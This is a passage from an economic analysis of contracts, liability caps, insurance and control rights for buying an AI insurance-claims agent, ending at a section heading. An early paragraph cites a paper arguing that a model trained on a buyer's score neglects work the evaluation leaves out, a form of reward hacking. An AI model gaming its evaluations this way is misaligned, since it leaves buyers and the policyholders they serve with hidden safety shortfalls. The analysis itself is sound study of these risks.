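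Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result for jobs in which the worker doesn't mind how effort is split between the parts. If the job is worthless without the unscored part, the best contract of the kind they study pays a fixed wage, because any bonus would draw all the effort to the scored part. They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts often do, because commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality. The proof assumes that people on a fixed wage will do some work willingly and divide it as asked. That is plausible for a builder who takes pride in the job, but less so for a vendor under pressure to cut costs.

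In the claims example, suppose a bonus for fast settlement leads the vendor to shift half of its safety effort to other work. The yearly risk rises from 3.3% to 5.8%, and the insurer's expected loss rises by $0.25m. The monthly score may keep improving, because a serious failure probably won't occur for years.

The same problem can arise inside the model if the vendor trains it to raise the buyer's score. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to an AI system with limited resources and proves that the system puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out. The paper also argues that this shortfall grows as agents gain tools, because a fault may lie in how any two tools work together, and twenty tools form 190 pairs. The result rests on assumptions about how training affects effort, not on experiments, so it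 is a better guide to the likely direction of the problem than to its size.

### Obligations that suit a score

Performance pay works best where results are frequent, cheap to check and close to what the buyer actually wants.

| Obligation | Is performance pay suitable? |
|---|---|
| Calculate the policyholder's excess correctly | Yes. Errors are common and a handler can check them |
| Use the promised model | Yes, if the promised model scores clearly higher. A good quantised copy may score the same |
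| Refuse few valid claims | Partly. Handlers must review a sample of refusals, because silence from policyholders proves little |
| Avoid a serious failure | No. A warranty creates the incentive at much lower cost |
| Test updates and report faults | No. The contract should set a payment for each omission |

The insurer should score a random sample of live claims, drawn after the agent has decided them. Otherwise the vendor could use a better model for the claims it expects the insurer to score.

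A buyer can also assign the two kinds of work to different parties. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong bonuses, and hard-to-measure tasks to another. The insurer could pay the vendor partly by score and hire an independent tester for a fixed fee to look for rare failures. The tester would have no reason to neglect storm claims in favour of routine ones, but a fixed fee would also give it little reason to search hard.

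## Liability caps, bonds and insurance

Warranties, audit penalties and forecasting penalties all motivate the vendor through money it may have to pay, so the most it can be made to pay limits their effect. Standard AI contracts cap that amount at about a year's fees. Even without a cap in the contract, a vendor with few assets can't pay more than it has.

### How a $0.5m cap changes effort

Suppose the vendor gives a 75% warranty, but another clause caps its total liability at $0.5m. The vendor then bears only 5% of a $10m loss. Its risk reduction v falls from 0.0375 to 0.0025, and its yearly spending on safety falls from about $141,000 to $625.

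The insurer now bears $9.5m, so it raises its spending from about $5,000 to $75,000, but this makes up for only a third of the vendor's reduction. The yearly chance of failure rises from 5.8% to 8.2%, and the expected total cost rises from $0.729m to $0.893m, close to the $0.917m cost with no warranty.

Raising the cap slightly doesn't help much. A $1m cap doubles v and quadruples the vendor's safety spending, but only to $2,500.

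The cap also affects which failures the vendor tries to prevent. Under a $0.5m cap, the vendor would owe the same amount for a fault that costs the insurer $0.7m as for one that costs it $10m, so it has no reason to work on the larger one first. If the cap covers a whole year, one early failure can use it up, and the vendor would then owe nothing for further failures until renewal.

### Vendors that cannot pay

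Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" if it can't pay for all the harm it may cause. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Such a party takes too little care and takes up activities it should avoid. For example, an electricity company with $100m in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

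A start-up with $2m in assets that gives the 75% warranty effectively has a $2m liability cap. It will spend about $10,000 a year on safety. Even if it knew its model was the riskier kind, it would sell at the usual $0.5m fee, because it would expect to pay out only about $0.4m.

This unwritten cap costs more than a written one if the insurer doesn't notice it. An insurer that knows it can recover only $2m will review more claims itself, and the total cost is about $0.830m. An insurer that mistakenly expects to recover $7.5m will review fewer, and the total cost is about $0.874m. The insurer should therefore check the vendor's accounts before relying on a warranty.

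Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, because a party that takes proper care escapes liability. If the insurer does its share of the work, a vendor with just over $3.3m in assets would do all of its efficient work under a negligence rule, but only a third of it under a full outcome warranty. However, a negligence rule works only if a court can judge how much care the vendor took.

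### Why vendors want caps

Vendors have reasonable arguments for limiting their liability. Morgan Lewis reports that vendors complain open-ended liability is hard to reconcile with their fees, particularly if losses appear long after delivery. A vendor that might owe $7.5m needs reserves, credit or insurance, and it will charge the buyer for keeping that money available as well as for the payments it expects to make.

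Suppose each dollar of maximum liability costs the vendor k dollars a year to keep available. With a cap of C (in millions of dollars, up to 7.5), the total cost becomes

0.729 + (C/10 − 0.75)²/3 + kC

and the best cap is 7.5 − 150k. If k is 1%, the companies should set the cap at $6m, and if k is 2%, at $4.5m. The standard $0.5m cap is best only if k is about 4.7%.

A cap is also useful because the insurer controls how the agent is used. The insurer could extend the agent from household claims to commercial ones, raising the cost of a serious failure from $10m to $30m. Under an uncapped 75% warranty, the vendor would then have to pay $22.5m, although it set its fee for a much smaller risk. Morgan Lewis warns against turning the vendor into "an insurer of decisions it cannot control". A $7.5m cap would limit the vendor's liability to its share of a household failure without weakening its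 incentives for household claims.

### Failures that hit every customer

Suppose the vendor gives the 75% warranty to 100 customers like this insurer. It would expect to pay them about $44m a year. If the customers' failures were independent, the chance of it owing more than $90m in any year would be below 1%. Fees of $0.8m per customer would bring in $80m a year, so a modest reserve would be enough.

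But the customers all run the same model. If one flaw hits all of them at once, the vendor owes $750m. At a 5.8% yearly risk, this would happen about once in 17 years. The average yearly bill is still $44m, but the vendor needs more than eight times as much money in reserve.

The best cap depends heavily on whether failures are independent across customers. With reserves costing 5% a year, independent failures would make k about 0.6%, because the vendor could use the same reserve for many customers, and the best cap would be about $6.6m. If failures hit all customers at once, k is the full 5% and the formula gives a best cap of zero.

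That answer is too favourable to vendors, because the formula counts the whole cost of the safety work against one contract. A vendor does much of its testing once for all its customers. Twenty contracts with $0.5m caps expose it to $10m in total liability, enough to make it do the work that would be efficient for one customer. More work would still be worthwhile, since a failure affecting all twenty customers would cost them $200m. But a large vendor has much more reason to be careful than one customer's cap suggests.

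### Choosing a cap

Caps differ in how much effort they encourage and in what the buyer has to prove. The table is based on an outcome warranty large enough that the cap limits the payment, and it includes the cost of the vendor's safety work for one customer.

| Cap | Vendor's yearly safety spending | Total cost | What the insurer must prove, besides the failure and its loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year's fees ($0.5m) | $625 | $0.893m | Nothing more |
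| Five years' fees ($2.5m) | $15,600 | $0.813m | Nothing more |
| $7.5m for listed harms, $0.5m for others | $55,000 | $0.755m | That the harm is on the list |
| $0.5m, except for gross negligence | $10,000 | $0.827m | How little care the vendor took |
| Never less than half the insurer's loss | $62,500 | $0.750m | Nothing more, but the size of the loss matters more |

The third row assumes that the list covers 60% of serious failures and that the vendor's work reduces all kinds of failure equally. The fourth assumes that gross negligence means doing less than a fifth of the efficient amount of work.

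A cap set as a multiple of fees is easy to apply, but the fee has little to do with the harm a model can cause. If competition halves the agent's price, a cap of one year's fees also halves, and the vendor's safety spending falls to $156.

Morgan Lewis suggests separate or higher caps for risks such as intellectual property infringement, breaches of confidentiality or data protection, and regulatory violations. Thousands of wrongful refusals might count as a regulatory violation, but the insurer would do better to name them explicitly. The vendor may then concentrate on the listed harms and neglect the rest.

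The gross-negligence exception can work even if the insurer could rarely prove its case. Meeting this low standard costs the vendor about $5,600 a year more than it would otherwise spend, after allowing for lower expected payments. If it falls short, it could owe another $9.5m after a failure, so a 1% chance of being found out is enough to make meeting the standard worthwhile. But the exception raises the vendor's effort only to that low standard, and it isn't yet clear what courts will treat as gross negligence in developing an AI model.

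A floor tied to the buyer's loss keeps the vendor's share constant as losses grow. It also brings back the open-ended risk that vendors object to, so the companies might add an upper limit of $7.5m.

### Bonds and escrow

Raising the liability cap above $2m won't help the buyer if the vendor has only $2m. The vendor could instead raise money from investors and deposit it in advance, as a bond or in escrow. In escrow, a bank holds the money until the companies agree who should receive it or a court decides. *Deal Insurance* (Griffith 2020), a study of company acquisitions, describes such deposits as a kind of hostage. Among uninsured deals in which the seller gave an indemnity and put money in escrow, the median deposit was 6% of the purchase price.

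A $7.5m deposit would restore the start-up's full incentive under the 75% warranty, but it may cost too much. If tying up the money costs 5% a year, the deposit costs $375,000, while replacing a $0.5m cap with the full warranty saves only about $163,000. At 1%, the deposit costs $75,000 and is worth making. (A vendor's customers could share one deposit, which would keep its incentive but pay each of them less after a common failure.)

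Buyers or governments could also refuse to deal with vendors that have too few assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that such a rule keeps out the parties with the least reason to be careful, but also some whose activities are worthwhile. The best asset requirement is therefore always below the full amount of the harm. In the claims example, a strict requirement would exclude a start-up whose agent is worth $0.28m a year even without a warranty.

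### When insurance weakens incentives

The vendor could also insure its warranty with another company, called the underwriter here to distinguish it from the insurer that buys the agent.

If the underwriter covers the whole $7.5m for a fixed premium, a failure costs the vendor nothing, so the vendor does no safety work. The insurer expects to recover 75% of any loss, so it does very little safety work. The yearly chance of failure rises to 9.6% and the total cost to $0.964m, which is worse than having no warranty. An underwriter that foresaw this would need a premium of about $0.72m to break even.

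The result is much better if the underwriter can see the vendor's safety work and adjust the premium to match. Each percentage point of risk that the vendor removes then saves it $75,000 in premium, the same amount it would have saved in expected payments without insurance. The total cost returns to $0.729m, plus whatever the underwriter spends on monitoring. If monitoring isn't possible, the underwriter can require a deductible, but a $2m deductible gives the vendor no more incentive than the start-up had with $2m in assets.

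Vendors with few assets most need liability cover but have the least reason to buy it. In Shavell's example of the party with $30,000, 70% of the premium for full cover would go toward liability it could never have paid itself. Shavell proves that a party indifferent to risk won't buy any cover if its assets are less than the possible harm. The insurer would therefore have to make a policy a condition of the contract.

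Required insurance helps only if the underwriter can observe how much care the insured takes. Shavell considers a person with $100,000 who might cause $1m of harm. Without insurance, reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves this person $100 in expected liability. With $500,000 of cover and a premium that reflects care, it saves $500. If the premium doesn't reflect care, cover usually weakens the incentive, partly because paying the premium leaves the person with less to lose. In that case, requiring people to hold assets may work better than requiring insurance.

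Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, reaches a related conclusion about firms, such as radiology practices, that pledge to pay for AI errors their staff fail to catch. Such a pledge can signal competence in the way that a warranty can signal quality. At fair premiums, the range of jobs for which a single pledge can separate competent firms from others depends on

the firm's own capital + q × the underwriter's capital

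where q is the chance that the underwriter's audit reveals how competent the firm is. If the firm has $2m and the underwriter $8m, the sum is $6m when q is 50% and only $2m when the underwriter never checks. The model assumes that firms know their own competence, so it says more about safety practices than about an unknown p0. But it is a good reason for a buyer to ask what the vendor's underwriter inspected as well as how much it covers.

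### Exclusions and specialist cover in 2026

American insurers have begun to exclude generative AI (AI that produces output such as text and images) from ordinary business policies. Many use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO). *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports on three exclusions, as described by Verisk, ISO's parent company. All three apply to commercial general liability policies, which cover a business against claims such as injury and property damage.

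| Form | What it excludes if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

ISO's generative AI exclusion forms for commercial general liability (CGL) policies became available in January 2026. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by April, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had each filed to use them or their own equivalents. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) cites a nationwide count by Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, which found 4,078 state filing records by July 31, of which 2,369 were in force, up from none in mid-2025.

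These are counts of regulatory filings, not policies, although the earlier title refers to "thousands of CGL policies." Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that nobody would know how widely insurers use the exclusions until policies come up for renewal.

The broadest form of the exclusion could apply to a claim even if a contractor had used AI only for a single estimate that contributed to it. The exclusion would probably matter less to the insurer in the claims example, because wrongful refusals mostly cause financial loss, not injury or property damage. The relevant cover would be an errors and omissions policy, which covers mistakes in professional work. Some of the filings that Trades Coverage counted concern such policies.

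Many other policies don't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that there is no clear standard yet and that this omission could lead to disputes over cyber, errors and omissions, and third-party claims. A warranty from a vendor with few assets may therefore depend on a policy whose coverage is uncertain until someone makes a claim.

Bauer reports that specialist policies expressly covering AI liability appeared in 2025 and 2026, with yearly limits per organisation in the eight figures. Such a policy could pay for one $10m failure, but even a $99m limit would cover less than a seventh of the vendor's $750m bill if failures hit 100 customers at once. Rosanes finds no replacement among "admitted" products, those that state-licensed insurers sell, so the specialist policies presumably come from outside that market.

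In an interview with Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Erin Kenneally says that most companies have no AI-specific insurance policy and that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. Kenneally also says that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. If so, an underwriter that asks only its usual cyber-security questions will learn little about an AI agent. But Kenneally's company aims to supply underwriters with better evidence, so it would benefit if they agreed.

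### Insuring unknown faults in acquisitions

Company acquisitions provide better evidence on insuring against faults that neither party knows about. Representation and warranty insurance pays if a seller's statements about its company prove false. Griffith surveyed insurers, brokers, lawyers and private-equity managers, and compared 270 acquisition agreements that mentioned this insurance with 274 that didn't. A typical policy covered losses of up to 10% of the purchase price, above a deductible of about 1%, for a premium of about 3% of the amount covered.

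The insurance largely replaced the seller's own liability. Where the seller gave an indemnity, the median cap was 1% of the price in insured deals and 10% in uninsured ones. Sellers also seemed more willing to make broad promises when an insurer would pay. Clauses that remove the word "material" and similar limits from a warranty appeared in 78% of insured deals and 63% of uninsured ones.

The policies exclude any breach that the people working on the deal knew about beforehand. Griffith argues that this protects underwriters from adverse selection, in which customers buy cover because they know their risk is unusually high. Buyers and sellers can't exploit knowledge they don't have, so a risk about which the vendor and insurer are equally ignorant is easier to insure than one the vendor has secretly measured.

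But excluding known faults gives the parties a reason not to look for them, as a knowledge qualifier does. Underwriters respond by reviewing the buyer's investigation and excluding areas it examined poorly, so the buyer can lose cover either by finding a problem or by failing to look for one. A policy for an AI model could require agreed tests and still cover any faults they reveal, provided the vendor fixes them or withdraws the model.

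The evidence on whether insurance makes parties careless is mixed. Griffith's respondents often said that insurance led to less thorough investigation, but there was little sign of this in the contracts, where warranties took up 24% of the words in insured agreements and 22% in uninsured ones. The survey reports opinions, but it is probably more informative because word counts are a crude measure of care.

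Insuring AI risk is harder than insuring acquisitions in at least two ways. The insurer AIG receives claims on about 20% of its acquisition policies, and several of Griffith's respondents said that settlements rarely exceed the deductible. Underwriters can learn from many small, mostly unrelated claims, but rare failures of a shared model give them no such record. Insurance can also discourage an AI vendor from doing the safety work that remains after the policy begins.

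### Underwriting agents from their logs

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose pricing insurance from the logs of what agents do. They argue that the model's name isn't enough, because the same model might be harmless in a test system and ruinous in a payments department. Their method estimates the possible loss from each run of an agent in three steps:

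1. It sorts the agent's actions into types, such as reading, writing, sending messages, moving money and deleting.
2. It scores each action on how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late it comes in the run, and how clearly the agent caused it. The first score multiplies the rest, so merely reading a file adds no risk.
3. It combines the scores with the customer's assets and the policy's deductible and limit to estimate the loss that the customer could claim.

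The premium is the sum of the expected loss, a margin, and a charge based on the average of the worst 5% of losses. The same loss estimates can trigger human review before an action takes effect. If a claims handler's review costs $10 and would prevent a 0.1% chance of a $20,000 loss, the agent should wait for it, because the review avoids an average loss of $20.

The method reduced the average pricing error on simulated customers from about $17,700 to $569 per run. On 1,000 real logs from coding agents, the reviews it triggered reduced the average of the worst 5% of estimated losses by 72%. Human experts accepted 295 of 300 labels from the method without changes.

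These results are less impressive than they look, because insurers have no claims history for AI agents and the dollar losses are based on assumptions. The scores also predicted failure only modestly. Given a failed run and a successful one, they would rank the failed run as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more complex model reached 68%, but Xu and colleagues preferred scores that a claims adjuster could inspect.

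Logs seem more useful for showing what an agent could damage than for revealing a hidden fault. A wrongful refusal, for example, may produce almost the same record as a correct one. Xu and colleagues also think that only agents with a defined job and limited permissions are insurable. Setting a premium requires more past runs when an agent can do more kinds of things, and there is no clear limit to what a general-purpose agent can do. The claims agent would qualify, but the premium would have to change if the insurer using it gave it new powers.

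Better logs also don't solve the problem of failures that hit many customers at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update costs every customer $10m, and in other years the average loss is $0.5m. A formula from Xu and colleagues then gives a standard deviation of at least about $0.95m for the average loss per customer, however many customers the underwriter insures. Xu and colleagues suggest limits, exclusions, reinsurance (insurance for underwriters) or public support for such losses.

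### What underwriters do not know

An underwriter with many customers may know more than a vendor or buyer about common failures. It probably knows no more than they do about rare ones, because its customers share a few underlying models and there are no past claims to check a first guess against. An underwriter assessing the claims agent would also have to start from an average risk of about 0.10.

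An insurer without relevant claims data could still sell cover by charging much more. One underwriter told Griffith that an insurance company did this for contractors' workers in the Iraq war. The contractors could pass the cost on to the US government. The claims insurer can't pass the cost on in this way, so a high enough premium would end the deal.

As with a warranty, the underwriter can reward safety work without knowing p0, but it must know how much risk each safety measure removes. It can check that the vendor tested the agent on 3,000 storm claims, but not whether those tests reduced the yearly chance of a serious failure by 3 percentage points or 0.3. The right discount would be $225,000 in the first case and $22,500 in the second. If the underwriter guesses wrong, vendors will spend money on the measures that earn the largest discounts, even if other work would prevent more failures.

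## Decision rights over the model

No contract term can depend on p0, but the companies will learn more during the year from complaints, failed tests and problems at other customers. One of them will then have to decide whether to pause the agent, change it or carry on. They can agree in the contract who makes that decision, even if they can't predict what they will learn.

### Residual control and hold-up

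Economists call authority over everything a contract leaves open *residual control*. It usually comes with ownership, since the owner of a machine may do anything with it that no law or contract forbids. Grossman and Hart built their 1986 theory on this idea, and Hart and Moore extended it in 1990. They wanted to explain why control matters if the parties can always renegotiate.

Their explanation depends on money spent before the renegotiation. Suppose a power company builds a plant beside a coal mine and has no other cheap source of coal. If the mine can stop deliveries in some situation the contract doesn't cover, it can demand a higher price and take part of the plant's benefit, which is called hold-up. The two companies will probably reach a deal and the coal will keep coming, but a power company that foresees the hold-up may build a smaller plant or none.

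Control protects its holder from hold-up, so under the theory control should go to the party whose investment matters more. This reasoning applies only to investments that a contract can't require or secure through reporting rules.

### The right to pause

Suppose the claims contract has no warranty and the insurer has paid the fee in advance. Each company can see how much safety work the other has done but couldn't prove it. Then a newspaper reports trouble at another insurer using the same model. The contract doesn't cover this situation, and one of the two companies has the right to pause the agent.

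If the vendor has the right to pause the agent, it can refuse to restart it until the insurer pays more. If they split the gains from restarting equally, each company gets half of any improvement in the agent's value, whichever company produced it. Both foresee this, so each does half the safety work that would be efficient, as it would under a 50% warranty. If only the insurer can pause the agent, the vendor can't demand more money this way, so it does no safety work.

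The insurer could also spend $0.3m rebuilding its claims office around the agent, which would make the agent worth an extra $0.5m that year. If the vendor can pause the agent, the insurer keeps only $0.25m of that gain, so it won't spend the $0.3m.

| | Vendor can pause | Insurer can pause |
|---|---|---|
| Safety costs and expected loss | $0.750m | $0.917m |
| Net gain from rebuilding the claims office | $0 | $0.200m |
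| Joint gain for the year | $0.450m | $0.483m |

The insurer should therefore have the right here, but only by a narrow margin. If the rebuilding produced a net gain of less than about $0.167m, the vendor should have the right instead.

A 75% warranty gives the vendor a reason to do safety work no matter who can pause the agent, so the right to pause it can go to the insurer. The joint gain rises to about $0.67m.

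The case for giving the vendor the right to pause also depends on the insurer being able to see the vendor's safety work. If that work is hidden, as it usually is, the insurer won't pay more for it in a renegotiation, so the right to pause gives the vendor no reason to do it. The vendor can still see how heavily the insurer has come to rely on the agent and exploit that reliance.

### Stopping a bad model

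Under the 75% warranty, an insurer that has paid for the year still gains about $0.75m from using a model with p0 at 0.22, while the vendor loses about $1.48m. If both companies know the risk, the vendor can pay the insurer to stop, and a payment halfway between those figures would be about $1.11m. If the vendor has the right to withdraw the agent, the agent still stops, but the vendor pays nothing.

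A compromise would let the vendor end the warranty for future losses by giving notice and refunding the unused fee. If the fee were $0.8m, a vendor that learned at the start of the year that its model was the riskier one would give notice, since the refund would be less than the $1.48m it would expect to pay under the warranty. The insurer would then stop using the agent, even if it hadn't learned of the risk itself, because it would lose money without the warranty. A vendor that still didn't know the risk would expect the warranty to cost $0.58m and would leave it in place.

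However, there may be no time to negotiate. In the coastal storm, the agent wrongly refused 3,000 households. If those refusals were spread evenly over ten days, 900 of them would happen during three days of talks. Once the companies have paid for their safety work, the agent is worth running only while the yearly chance of failure is below 12%, because it brings in $1.2m a year and a failure costs $10m. The usual chance under the warranty is 5.8%, so a pause is worthwhile once the risk has roughly doubled. A five-day pause costs about $16,000 in an ordinary week, but more during a storm, when human claims handlers are already busy.

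Both companies should probably be able to stop the agent quickly, since the vendor hears about failures at other customers and the insurer hears about them from its own policyholders. To keep the vendor from using a pause as leverage, the contract could limit a vendor's pause to five days unless the vendor produces evidence of a fault, and suspend the fee during the pause.

### Hosted models and downloadable weights

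A buyer's control over the model depends partly on where the model runs. Most buyers use a hosted model, which stays on the vendor's computers. Some vendors let customers download the weights and run the model themselves.

| Decision | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Change or retire the model | The vendor decides, subject to any notice it owes | The buyer decides; the vendor can only offer a new version |
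| Freeze a version | Possible while the vendor keeps that version running | Possible while the buyer has suitable hardware |
| Keep logs | The vendor has many of them, so the buyer needs a right to copies | The buyer has them, and the vendor sees only what the buyer sends |
| Pause | Either company can do it | Only the buyer can do it |
| Roll back | The vendor must have kept the old version | The buyer can keep its own copy |
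| Leave | The buyer loses the model and may lose its adaptations | The buyer can keep using the model if the licence allows |

In July 2026 more than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter in favour of open weights. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports their argument that such models help users avoid lock-in to one provider, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. The lock-in argument is essentially the one about hold-up. (Nvidia also sells the chips on which buyers would run the models.)

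Downloading the weights has a safety drawback, though. If the vendor finds the storm-surge fault, it can correct a hosted agent for every customer that afternoon, but an insurer with its own copy may keep using the faulty version for months. The vendor also receives fewer failure reports and has less reason to keep looking for faults after the sale. A possible compromise is to put the weights in escrow and release them to the insurer only if the vendor retires the model early or goes out of business.

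### Control that moves after an incident

Releasing weights from escrow is a form of contingent control, in which authority passes from one party to the other after an event that a court can verify. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton analysed such arrangements in 1992 for a founder who needs an investor's money. The investor wants a return, while the founder also cares about keeping the firm going. They can't specify in advance when the firm should close, but their contract can depend on its results. In some cases the best contract leaves the founder in charge after good results and gives the investor control after bad ones, much as a lender gains power over a borrower that defaults.

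The claims contract could let the vendor manage updates until reviewers confirm 100 wrongful refusals in a month. The insurer could then freeze the agent, return it to the previous version or block further changes for 90 days. Because the trigger is a count of confirmed refusals, nobody would have to prove p0.

Such a trigger will sometimes go off when the model is safer. Suppose that over a year it is as accurate as the imperfect pre-deployment test, going off for 60% of riskier models and 5% of safer ones. An alarm then raises the estimated yearly chance of failure to about 14%, so the insurer should stop using the agent. If the trigger instead goes off for 20% of safer models, an alarm raises the estimate only to about 9%, and more than half of the alarms are false. An automatic shutdown would usually be a mistake in that case, whereas an insurer that only gains control can investigate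 and keep using the agent.

The insurer could also use a false alarm to demand a lower fee, which is a reason to limit how long its control lasts. A vendor that loses control whenever it reports an incident has a reason not to report. The insurer's complaint files, which the vendor could audit, would be a better trigger for transferring control than the vendor's reports.

### The US government's AI clause

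The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's purchasing, has written many of these rights into a standard clause, GSAR 552.239-7001. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026 as a "class deviation", which lets GSA use new terms before completing formal rulemaking. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert by the law firm Wiley, the clause covers purchases of chatbots, agents and similar products built on large language models, if the model is a material feature and handles government data. The clause takes precedence over conflicting vendor terms.

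*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describe the GSA policy's main provisions on control.

| Matter | What the final clause provides |
|---|---|
| Replacing or retiring a model | Reasonable efforts to give access to the successor alongside the old model, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one |
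| Harmful changes | Notice within seven days of identifying a material change that worsens performance, truthfulness, bias or safety guardrails |
| Tests by the buyer | The government may run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it, and the contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools |
| Suspension | The government may suspend use at any time |
| Logs | A summary of the agent's recorded actions, sources and choices of model, so far as the system records them |
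| Leaving | Permanent deletion of government data and custom work, including fine-tuned weights, with written proof |

Wiley's alert describes a duty to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. An agent could presumably do a lot of harm without violating the clause. Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) reports that the March draft instead required incident reports within 72 hours, daily updates and preservation of evidence for 90 days. PubKGroup lists a 72-hour incident notice among the requirements of the June draft.

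Vendors opposed both the March and June drafts. The June draft added protection for trade secrets, a chance to correct problems before termination for cause, and a cap on what a contractor could owe for decommissioning a system, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also set the current 30-day and 15-day periods of successor access, which the law firm PilieroMazza called "far less burdensome" than the earlier terms.

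The main complaint about the June draft was that it made companies responsible for models they didn't control. Palantir, which builds software platforms that run other companies' models, called this "irrational" and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Will reports that Nvidia objected because the draft could also have imposed duties on publishers of open models who never see government data. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, said contractors couldn't force model providers to disclose an agent's intermediate steps.

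GSA gave way on part of this. The final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and it doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses only internally. It drops most of the draft's language on "unbiased AI principles", although contractors must still supply related documentation on request (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). It also sets the cap on decommissioning costs after termination for cause at 25% of the order's value. However, it strengthens the government's power to suspend use by removing the June draft's limit, "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed".

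That right is probably the most dependable in the clause, because the government doesn't have to prove anything before using it. The duties on vendors are easier to evade. "Reasonable efforts" is hard to judge in court. The seven-day period starts only when the contractor identifies the harmful change, so the contractor benefits from not looking, as it would under a knowledge qualifier. The government's right to run its own tests partly makes up for this.

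The clause also gives the buyer no power to keep an old model running. If a third party provides the model and retires it, the contractor must pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to supply the successor when it becomes available. Zava gives a current example. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, giving them 61 days' notice. OpenAI had scheduled its model evaluation tools to shut down on the same day, so a customer that relied on those tools might have had to rebuild its tests while choosing a new model.

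Zava recommends that private buyers copy the clause's structure but not expect to have GSA's bargaining power. The claims insurer would need staff as well as access, because checking 3,000 test claims at ten minutes each takes 500 hours, or about three handlers working full time for a month. Finishing within a 15-day window would take about six handlers.

### A veto over updates

The insurer might prefer a stronger right than GSA's, the right to refuse any update it has not yet tested. Suppose that 1 update in 20 turns a safer model into the riskier kind, adding 15 percentage points to the yearly chance of failure, and that each update stays in place for a year. Updates would then cause an average of $75,000 in damage each. A test that catches 60% of bad updates would prevent $45,000 of that and cost $30,000 in handlers' time, for a net saving of $15,000 per update.

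If the update is a safety fix that removes five percentage points of risk, waiting 30 days for the test adds $41,000 to the expected loss, and the veto does more harm than good. The veto would do much more harm if attackers already knew about the fault. Testing every update this thoroughly also makes no sense if the vendor issues one a month, because each test would then protect the insurer for only a month and save about $3,750.

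A better rule would let the vendor install urgent fixes immediately and let the insurer return to the previous version if one causes trouble. Vendors may be tempted to label ordinary updates as urgent, so the contract should require them to describe the fault behind each urgent fix. The insurer could keep its veto for 30 days on major changes that aren't urgent. If it refuses a fix, it should bear any loss that the fix would have prevented, which is fairly easy to establish for something as specific as the storm-surge clause.

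The vendor also needs a limit on how many old versions it must support. Twenty insurers with unlimited vetoes could use twenty different versions, and the vendor would have to monitor and repair every version with less evidence about each.

### Repeat dealing and reputation

Because companies want the other side's future business, they keep many promises that no court could enforce. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that this works only if a seller's future profits are worth more than it would gain by cheating, so customers may have to pay more than good work costs to provide.

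Suppose the claims vendor promises the full efficient level of safety work, which costs $250,000 a year, and the insurer will leave after any serious failure. The vendor earns $250,000 a year after paying for the work. If it discounts future profits at 10% a year, the insurer's future business is worth about $1.9m. Neglecting the work raises the chance of failure by five percentage points, an expected loss of about $94,000 in future profits. The vendor will break its promise because neglect saves it $250,000.

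A vendor with twenty such customers has much more to lose. It does the safety work once for all of them, and their future business is worth about $73m. If a public failure would drive them all away, neglecting that work carries an expected loss of about $3.7m, which is ample reason to do it. This may largely explain why established vendors take more care than their contracts require.

But the calculation assumes that every failure becomes public and that customers blame the vendor. If customers could trace only one failure in fifty to the vendor, neglect would put only about $0.1m at risk. The vendor's incentive is also weaker when failures are very rare. If neglect raised the yearly chance of failure from 0.1% to 0.3%, the vendor would risk about $0.19m to save $0.25m, even if all twenty customers were ready to leave. The incentive weakens further when customers can't easily switch vendors,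 because they may stay after a failure.

An insurer can trust a vendor's promise not to abuse its decision rights more than its promise to test for rare failures, because reputation enforces the first promise better. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy showed in 2002 that who holds control affects how tempting it is to break an informal promise. A vendor with the right to pause the agent will sometimes be tempted to use that right to raise the fee, but the insurer would notice immediately and could warn other customers.

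## Harm to people outside the contract

A vendor's fear of losing customers does little to protect people who never chose the vendor. If an insurer's AI agent wrongly refuses a family's burst-pipe claim, the family may have to borrow money for repairs or live for months in a damp house. If the insurer pays the claim later, it usually pays for the pipe but doesn't compensate the family for those months. The vendor and the insurer have no reason to consider this harm when they negotiate, because neither of them bears it.

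### A second $10m loss

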